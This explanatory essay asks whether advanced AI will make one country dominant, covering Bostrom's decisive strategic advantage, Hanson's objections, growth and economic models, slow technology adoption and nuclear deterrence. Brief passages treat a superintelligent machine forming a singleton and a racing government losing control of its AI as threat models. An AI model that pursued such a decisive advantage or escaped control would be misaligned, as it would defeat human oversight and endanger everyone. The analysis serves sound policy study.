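# Will advanced AI push the international order toward a single dominant power?

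## What the question means and where it came from

Scholars of international relations use "polarity" to mean the number of states in the first rank of power. A unipolar order has one such state, a bipolar order has two and a multipolar order has several. Some analysts expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to leave the world with only one, because the country that leads in AI would pull too far ahead for any rival to resist. Others expect at least two to remain. The dispute began among philosophers, economists and computer scientists who were not thinking mainly about countries, and people still largely use their vocabulary to discuss it.

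The number of great powers matters because it determines how much difference one state can make by choosing a side. Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war* dates multipolarity from the eighteenth century to 1945 and treats American entry as decisive in both world wars. After 1945, no third country could tip the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union by joining one of them. After 1990, no combination of states could have defeated the United States in a major war. According to the Hoover Institution, unipolar systems, in which one superpower has almost unmatched military strength, are the rarest in history.

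### The best model, the most power, and the power to dictate

A country can lead in AI in three senses, which writers often confuse. Its companies may have the AI model that performs best on tests and in use. The country may have the most power overall, counting its economy, armed forces and allies. Or it may be able to dictate to other great powers, making demands that even a nuclear-armed state has to accept.

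Having the best model does not guarantee having the most power. A company can sell access to its model abroad, so that firms and armies in many countries share the benefit. Katja Grace (2014) described an extreme case in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Copies of an AI system could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. Grace noted that new technologies usually turn out that way.

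The most powerful country also can't always dictate to others. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still imposed governments on Eastern Europe. Readers in Grace's group disagreed about whether Washington could have done more with its atomic monopoly. One thought that an atomic attack on Soviet cities in the first year might have led to world domination. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

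The AI literature also uses "unipolar" in a stronger sense than most scholars do. The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls an outcome unipolar only if one nation becomes able to disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with little retaliation, and then uses that position to control the future. If no nation ever gains that ability, and humanity survives, the outcome is multipolar. The world of 1995 was unipolar by most scholars' standard but multipolar by the essay's, since Russia could still have destroyed American cities. AI could therefore make the world unipolar in the scholars' sense without enabling any country to dictate to the others, and evidence that the weaker outcome is coming does little to show that the stronger one is.

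### Increasing returns and the basic AI terms

Technologies usually spread, so the expectation that a lead in AI would grow needs an explanation. The usual one is increasing returns, which means that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. For example, people choose the search engine with the best results, their searches give the company data to improve those results, and the improvement attracts more people. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) attributed Google's success partly to this cycle and partly to the fact that an AI service is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, which favours whichever company already has the most customers.

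A similar loop could run inside AI development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, including AI research. If developers used AGI to improve AI, each round of research could produce systems that do the next round faster. This burst of progress is called an intelligence explosion, and it might end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A shortage of compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, could still slow the loop, however good the AI systems doing the research had become.

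### Bostrom's single winner

Bostrom named the strongest version of the claim. In *Superintelligence*, he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A project that gained one might go on to form a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level. Bostrom had already written in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such a body must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The United States of the 1990s would not qualify, because it could not tax other states or redraw their borders at will.

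Bostrom's 2014 argument depends on timing. According to Grace's summary of his book, leading technology projects have in the past been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The importance of such a lead depends on the speed of what Bostrom calls the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose that capability doubles at a steady rate and that a follower is six months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if doubling takes a year, 64 times as capable if it takes a month (six doublings), and more than 60 million times as capable if it takes a week. If the doublings speed up, the ratio keeps growing, so a second project can begin its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence.

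Bostrom also considered factors other than speed. Ideas might leak from the leading project to its rivals, governments might regulate a project or seize its gains, and past a certain point a leader might find it easier to stay ahead. He expected large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming to want to monitor the projects or take them over, though a small project that was secret from the start could escape them. He also thought that people who gained a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely to form a singleton than a superintelligence in the same position, partly because people would be more cautious. One of Grace's readers observed that a government facing equal odds of hegemony and destruction would probably not take the gamble.

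The arithmetic of the takeoff is sound, but it covers only capability, and a project that is 64 times better at research does not automatically have 64 times as many missiles. Bostrom's conclusion depends on both a fast takeoff and a way to turn the lead into control before anyone interferes. In 2005 he wrote that a singleton could end arms races, but that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

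### Hanson's many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing the other side since 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, on their shared blog. The debate later became a book. Hanson accepts that machines may become much smarter than people and that the world economy may then grow much faster, but he doubts that one team could outpace everyone else combined.

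Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, describes what a "foom", slang for a sudden intelligence explosion in one place, would require. A team with tiny resources would have to find a large improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved AI would then help it find several more. Within hours to months, the team would be better at innovation, or at theft, than the entire world economy, including every other AI team working on the same problems. Unless this happens, Hanson sees no reason why law, competition, social norms and politics should fail to restrain AI companies when they restrain other powerful organisations tolerably well.

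His main reason for doubt is that innovation comes in many small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he pointed out that the performance of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since around 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas also usually need lots of small matching ones before they work. A team that finds one of these pieces usually sells access to it, which funds its next project and lets others build on the result. Hoarding the discovery would keep rivals from using it but give up that revenue. In this view, many actors advance together by building on each other's work.

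Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces fifteen supporting arguments from Hanson's book. Three of them are: the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of research, better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware, and humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who found the works Hanson cites weaker than the assertions they support. Deep learning also fits poorly with Hanson's view of intelligence as a large collection of specialised tools, since a single family of methods brought gains in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, as Dafoe pointed out in 2018. Hanson's forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks untenable, but the argument about small pieces does not depend on that date, because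 firms can trade and copy in a fast-moving field as well as in a slow one.

In a note for Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, though he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage. A larger team would need a smaller jump. With a budget of a hundred billion dollars, it would need to become roughly 100 times as productive. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its productivity to match everyone else combined, if everyone else's output stayed the same. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a small laboratory than against a large state.

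The state version has only limited historical support. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff might put one nation or project far enough ahead to gain such an advantage. But he acknowledged that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations rather than one, and that those nations kept each other in check. He later added a note that his original argument had "made a big mistake".

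The leader has some control over how quickly rivals can copy its work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reasoned that publishing code and research makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but also tightens the race and tempts competitors to skimp on safety. Copying takes time and effort even when the inventor hides nothing, so the inventor still gets a short monopoly. That monopoly would bring some profit in a slow takeoff, but in a fast enough one it could make the inventor dominant.

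### From projects to states

Dafoe's 2018 agenda, written at the Oxford group that became the research organisation GovAI, focused on governments, while Bostrom and Hanson had written mostly about projects and firms. It consists mostly of research questions. The economic ones start from winner-take-all markets, in which the top supplier captures most of the value. Dafoe saw signs of this in search, social networking and online retail, and thought AI could produce the same pattern internationally, with a handful of firms taking most of the income and countries without an AI industry shut out. He expected some governments to respond by spending heavily to keep AI capabilities at home. He asked how much China would gain from its ability to steer a large economy, collect citizens' data and exclude foreign competitors, and what the United States could do to reinforce its lead.

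Dafoe expected security concerns to dominate, or at least heavily shape, these economic ones once AI brought a strategic military benefit. AI might change how safe a country's nuclear forces are from a first strike, or whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Even the belief that it would could set off a race in which governments sacrifice safety to get ahead of each other. Dafoe left open whether the leading team could keep its lead by closing off its research, and whether it would matter if that team were a state. He also connected power between countries with power inside them. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could shift control from the public to a few leaders, which makes it matter a great deal who governs a dominant state.

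The question took about ten years to move from philosophy into government. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and GovAI grew out of the same institute, as Dafoe recounted in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". In a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, he discussed France's national AI strategy and the American defence authorisation act for 2019. That year he still counted the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West as a point in favour of an agreement on AI. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that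 superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a government programme to reach AGI first. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the group's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, speculative for its time. GovAI now takes the transformation as given, studies what decision-makers can do about it, and is expanding its staff in Washington.

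### Where the positions part

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides the belief in a single winner into three steps. First, AI takes over AI research and makes the leader impossible to catch. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that together give it a decisive strategic advantage. Third, it stops all other AI programmes by threat or by force. Sceptics need to refute only one step, and they differ over which one.

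Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks. The answer depends on whether increasing returns widen the lead faster than copying narrows it. This is the most measurable part of the dispute, because researchers can compare the best models of two countries year by year.

Whether a lead in AI turns into power over other states is harder to observe. A country could stay ahead for years while its factories and armed forces were slow to use the technology. It could also become much richer than its rivals and still have no reliable way to stop their nuclear missiles. An ordinary unipolar order requires only that the lead produce a large advantage in wealth and arms, but to dictate to a nuclear power, the leading country would also need a way to stop its missiles.

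The remaining disagreement is over whether rivals would let it happen, since they could act before the leader finishes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that nuclear states that caught another secretly building superintelligence would probably respond with threats, sabotage or pre-emptive attack. It puts the chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome at two in three, and the chance that the project tries and the world avoids an existential catastrophe at one in six. These figures are one person's guesses, and most of the gap between them comes from the fear that a government racing in secret would cut corners on safety and lose control of its AI.

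## The case that an AI lead grows into dominance

### From months of lead to military supremacy

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the boldest version of the argument in Situational Awareness (2024). He expected an intelligence explosion to give the leading country billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, which it would put to work on weapons. He compared the result to going through the military technology of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft and precision bombs, in less than ten years.

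Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. This is consistent with his figure of a century of progress in ten years, since research would then run ten times as fast as before and a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30. For a lead of three months to equal 25 years, research would have to run a hundred times as fast. Aschenbrenner accordingly calls a lead of months decisive only if the intelligence explosion is so rapid that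 a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

The comparison with the Gulf War is weaker on production. By 1991 the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a laboratory with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking needs no factories and might be enough to shut down an older military. He adds that robot factories could build more robot factories, until the leader had millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He believes these would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. His argument therefore depends on AI speeding up AI research, weapons research and manufacturing, and so far there is good evidence only about AI research.

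### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

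Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. The score is a ratio of computing time, so a model that needs 10 hours on a chip to match what an expert achieved in 20 scores 2.

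Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the experts, though the margin is uncertain. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, versus every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

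Other results from the same tests are less dramatic. Judged only by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, the models have improved at a steady pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The recent jump is therefore mostly in how quickly they reach a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no newly invented component in the 540 AI submissions they classified. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may simply reward skilful recombination. The tests also gave the models a clear and fast measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four problems, two models' scores fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. People also chose the problems, and Anthropic says its own staff are still much better than Claude at that part of research.

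AI progress also speeds up by less than the researchers do. The 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one kind of labour among several, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from training on more chips and data.

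All this supports the idea that AI can speed up its own development, but it doesn't yet show that any country's lead is growing. A laboratory outside the United States that can buy access to Opus 5.5 gets the same help from it as an American one. This feedback would favour one country only if its developers kept their best models to themselves for long enough to matter, or had far more compute to run them on.

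### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leader in AI could grow until the output of all other countries hardly mattered. He suggests this could give the leader what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

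In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. AGI and capable robots could break this pattern, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

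Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At every moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current output. With k = 0.01, an economy of size 8 starts out growing at 8% a year and an economy of size 4 at 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
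| 5 | 13.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 12 | 200 | 7.7 | 26 |

Under equal exponential growth, the ratio would still be 2 in year 12. The formula can't hold for long, since it gives the larger economy infinite output after twelve and a half years. It describes a phase that ends when growth reaches physical limits, and the outcome depends on how fast economies can grow before then. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of output. He thinks the most advanced technology might allow doublings within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

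Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. One is that the formula treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade with each other grow together, as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country got AGI at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson finds this plausible for an AI leader, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one third of it to eight thirds, the American share would be 73%, close to Davidson's estimate of about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

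Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. If America were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential machines for producing chips, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that other countries would suffer too. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That country could also loosen its ties gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms. This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides about equally. If the leader depended more on foreign machines than other countries depended on its AI, its share of total output would fall.

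Davidson takes the third objection, copying, most seriously. The leader has to discover each technology, while the others can buy the product, take it apart and learn from it. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing time to answer, made similar systems much easier to build. The leader's own companies would also work against a blockade. American AI firms would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose factories and workers the AI needs. The resulting robots would be in Germany, and Germans could use them to build more. To stop this, Washington would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, and risk losing the customers to Chinese firms.

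The last objection is that a group that leaves others behind could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

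To become dominant, the leader, whether a country or a bloc, must still meet two demanding conditions. It needs more than half of world output, and it must make a determined, well-coordinated effort to block copying, even at some cost to its own income. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its trade, or an American-led alliance could expand today's chip export controls into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian states. A China-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead.

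Even then, the advantage might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by expanding into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technological lead. It is unclear whether a country with only 60% of output could also claim 90% of those resources, because the others would have strong reasons to resist.

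### Whether copying can keep up

Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could put one nation decisively ahead, thinks Davidson overestimates how much other countries could gain by copying the leader. If AI made the leading country's progress a hundred times as fast, he argues, engineers abroad would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product and set up their own production, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that people hold now. Kokotajlo concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it were years, or perhaps only months, ahead in the intelligence explosion, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

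Davidson answered that the engineers abroad would have AI as well. If AI makes inventing a hundred times as fast, it should speed up copying by about as much, since the people copying have the finished product as a clue. It turned out that Kokotajlo was picturing a superintelligence on one side and unaided people on the other, while Davidson was picturing powerful AI on both.

That narrowed the dispute to how far behind the followers' AI would be, and for how long. Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lag could leave followers with AI too weak to copy the leader in time. But he expects software progress to level off eventually, and the followers to get equally good AI while the leader is still building factories. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the economy that matters by then.

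Who is right depends largely on how quickly robots and factories can multiply. As in Bostrom's takeoff, a six-month head start matters a great deal if they double every month, but little if they double once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. Nobody has built an industry that reproduces itself at either speed, so both positions rest on guesses about engineering. Kokotajlo's point about human speed is convincing where followers have no comparable AI, but much weaker if the leader's companies sell their best models abroad.

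### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models which combinations of such rates produce a lasting lead. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in income that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, in deployment (how much work each economy gives to AI) and in the hardware that runs AI.

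An equation describes how each gap changes over time, and all three start with a temporary head start for the leader. After that, the change in the technology gap depends on the gap's current size and on deployment, because developers learn from systems in use. The deployment gap widens when the leader has better technology and narrows as the follower deploys AI too, and its growth slows whenever deployment outruns the available hardware. The hardware gap widens as the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, and narrows as the follower builds its own.

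The most important number in the model is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. At −0.14, copying dominates and the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. If the number is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the gap widens. At +0.14, it would double in about five years. Because the model measures the gap in logarithms, doubling it turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

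A lead can grow even when this number is negative. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but each gap also widens the other. If both cross-effects are stronger than 0.2 and hardware is plentiful, the two gaps grow together. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more.

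Sytsma ran the model over 20 years with 4,000 sets of parameters. Between about 40% and 60% of the runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that gap. In 96% of the runs that reached it, the technology gap reinforced itself as AI improved AI. Another 82 runs reached it through accumulation alone, 80 through hardware investment and two through the flywheel. Sytsma's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years where AI improved AI, with some runs taking only three, and about 14.5 years for accumulation.

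These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for the technology feedback, so they are not probabilities. He drew the feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that a lead in AI reinforced itself by assumption in five eighths of the draws. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have cut that to three eighths. He chose the upper limit partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying, a point on which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree. The runs are better evidence about mechanisms, and they suggest that a lead can become self-reinforcing without an intelligence explosion, but that such cases are rarer and slower.

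Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective response, which he calls full-stack denial, both slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the accumulation runs but only 12% of the runs in which AI improved AI, or about a quarter of them if it was used early. A milder policy, limiting the leader's sales to other countries, prevented the gap in at most 19% of the accumulation runs and hardly any of the others.

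Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs in which AI improved AI support this conclusion better than the accumulation runs do. In the accumulation runs, denial at the fivefold gap succeeded only 30% of the time in its weak version but 93% in its strong version. A real follower could restrict the leader's hardware only if the leader depended on the follower, or on countries friendly to it, for chips, machines or materials.

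The model leaves out much of what Davidson worried about. Its two blocs don't trade goods with each other, and it includes no other countries that could ally with the follower or supply it. It also treats copying as happening at a fixed rate, although followers often have more to gain from copying when they are further behind. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size. That would weaken the claim that a follower can never recover, but it could still leave one country far richer than any other.

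The model also measures income, not the power to coerce. In Sytsma's example, if a leader were 100 times as rich as the follower and invested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year. He leaves open whether such a leader could make the follower obey, which would depend on political institutions, deterrence and both sides' choices.

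## The case that rival powers remain

### Adoption is slower than invention

Davidson's growth argument assumes that a country with AGI and capable robots can quickly use them to produce more output. In earlier technological revolutions, that step took decades. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of great-power competition around this delay in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that spreading a new technology through the whole economy does much more to raise a country above its rivals than inventing it first.

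The theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding described them as fundamental advances that keep improving and have many uses. They also bring their main benefits only after other things change around them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of factories, which saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after owners rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

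One of Ding's historical cases is Japan. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book (Wellisz 2024), recounts that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the world's leading economy because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it never did. Although Japan was ahead in some of the industries that made the technology, the United States got more productivity out of computers than its industrial rivals did. Ding and Dafoe attribute this partly to American universities, which adapted better to the demand for computing skills.

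If AI follows this pattern, having the best model will do little for a country whose hospitals, factories and ministries barely use it. But Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technologies, so his theory points towards an American advantage that builds up slowly, over decades.

Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces, where adoption has been just as slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radio by 1900, but the German air force lacked a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

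Armed forces also depended on civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few electrical engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, the Germans learned that army's marching orders from its own messages, and they captured 100,000 Russians. Ding and Dafoe compare Russia's military use of electricity with its submarines, a narrower technology in which it nearly kept pace with Britain, to argue that general backwardness didn't cause the electrical failures. The comparison gives their argument some support, but it is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German engines.

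Ding and Dafoe disagree with Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, who wrote in 2018 that AI might narrow the military gap between countries. Businesses drive most AI research, he reasoned, so if armies can use similar algorithms, advances will spread quickly and the first army to have them won't keep its advantage for long. He added that the opposite could happen if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if the cost of compute shut out all but the richest countries. Ding and Dafoe answer that getting a technology is not the same as adopting it, just as buying one dynamo doesn't electrify an army. Both arguments could be right, because Horowitz's is mainly about copying. A follower might obtain nearly the same models as the leader and still use them much less well.

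Ding and Dafoe estimated in 2021 that if AI followed the timetable of electricity, it would not have its main military effects until around the 2050s, though they acknowledged some evidence that the delays are getting shorter. After several years of rapid progress in AI, some researchers still expect a delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

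The best reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption, because AI engineers might redesign factories around it, which a dynamo couldn't do. Ding and Dafoe think the armies that gain most from AI will be those with many ordinary AI engineers to adapt general models to particular jobs, rather than a few star engineers. AGI could supply millions of these ordinary engineers. That would remove the kind of shortage that held back Russia, but not the kind of resistance found in the US Navy, where captains opposed radio because it weakened their authority.

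Fear can overcome resistance to adopting a new technology. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. A government that believed its survival was at stake might adopt AI much faster than a hospital or a bank would. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence that rivals will have time to respond than that they will keep up, though that time could be short in an emergency.

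### What AI would have to do to nuclear weapons

A rival that fell behind in both AI and income might still be able to destroy the leading power's cities with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. A country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the population behind it. With nuclear weapons, it can threaten that population without winning a battle, so a weak state that has them can make an invasion too dangerous for a strong one.

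Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, about 7% of America's and 2% of China's. In 1900 such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a great power. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America has been unable to stop North Korea's weapons programme despite having a far larger arsenal and economy.

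He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Much better AI would make a country stronger, but not necessarily more willing to risk nuclear war.

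To escape the auction, the leader would need AGI to enable either a disarming first strike, which destroys all the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them, or a near-perfect defence. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a country hides 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% raises the chance of destroying them all to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one survives. The attacker also couldn't be sure of these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real target.

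A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might get around this arithmetic by disabling every weapon at once. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by isolating their command systems more strictly from outside networks. He adds that such an attack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again.

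Defending against a nuclear attack looks even harder. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that a government could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. He allows that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat all these precautions, though nuclear weapons might not be the main worry by then.

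Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon relies on. To find hidden forces, a computer has to combine readings from many satellites, radars and underwater microphones into one reliable picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the version of this problem needed for a disarming strike may be intractable even for a superintelligence, and that the defender can always make it harder by adding decoys. Fearon thinks only that so many uncertain steps would leave any attacker without much confidence of success.

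Other analysts take the threat to hidden forces more seriously. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how advanced AI might detect a submarine from its wake or tiny changes in water temperature, and locate missile launchers on roads and railways much faster than people can. If AI could do both, a second strike would be much less secure. The essay nevertheless concludes that AI could help hide these forces as much as it helps find them. For instance, underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data.

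That conclusion is strongest when both sides have similar AI. A follower several years behind might not be able to produce decoys that fool the leader. But it could use some countermeasures that need no advanced AI, such as choosing patrol routes by tossing coins or, in a suggestion Fearon passes on, keeping missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where foreign submarine hunters can't reach them. The most dangerous time would be between a breakthrough in detection and the follower's response. Fearon doubts that a leader would risk a first strike even then, but he worries that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike.

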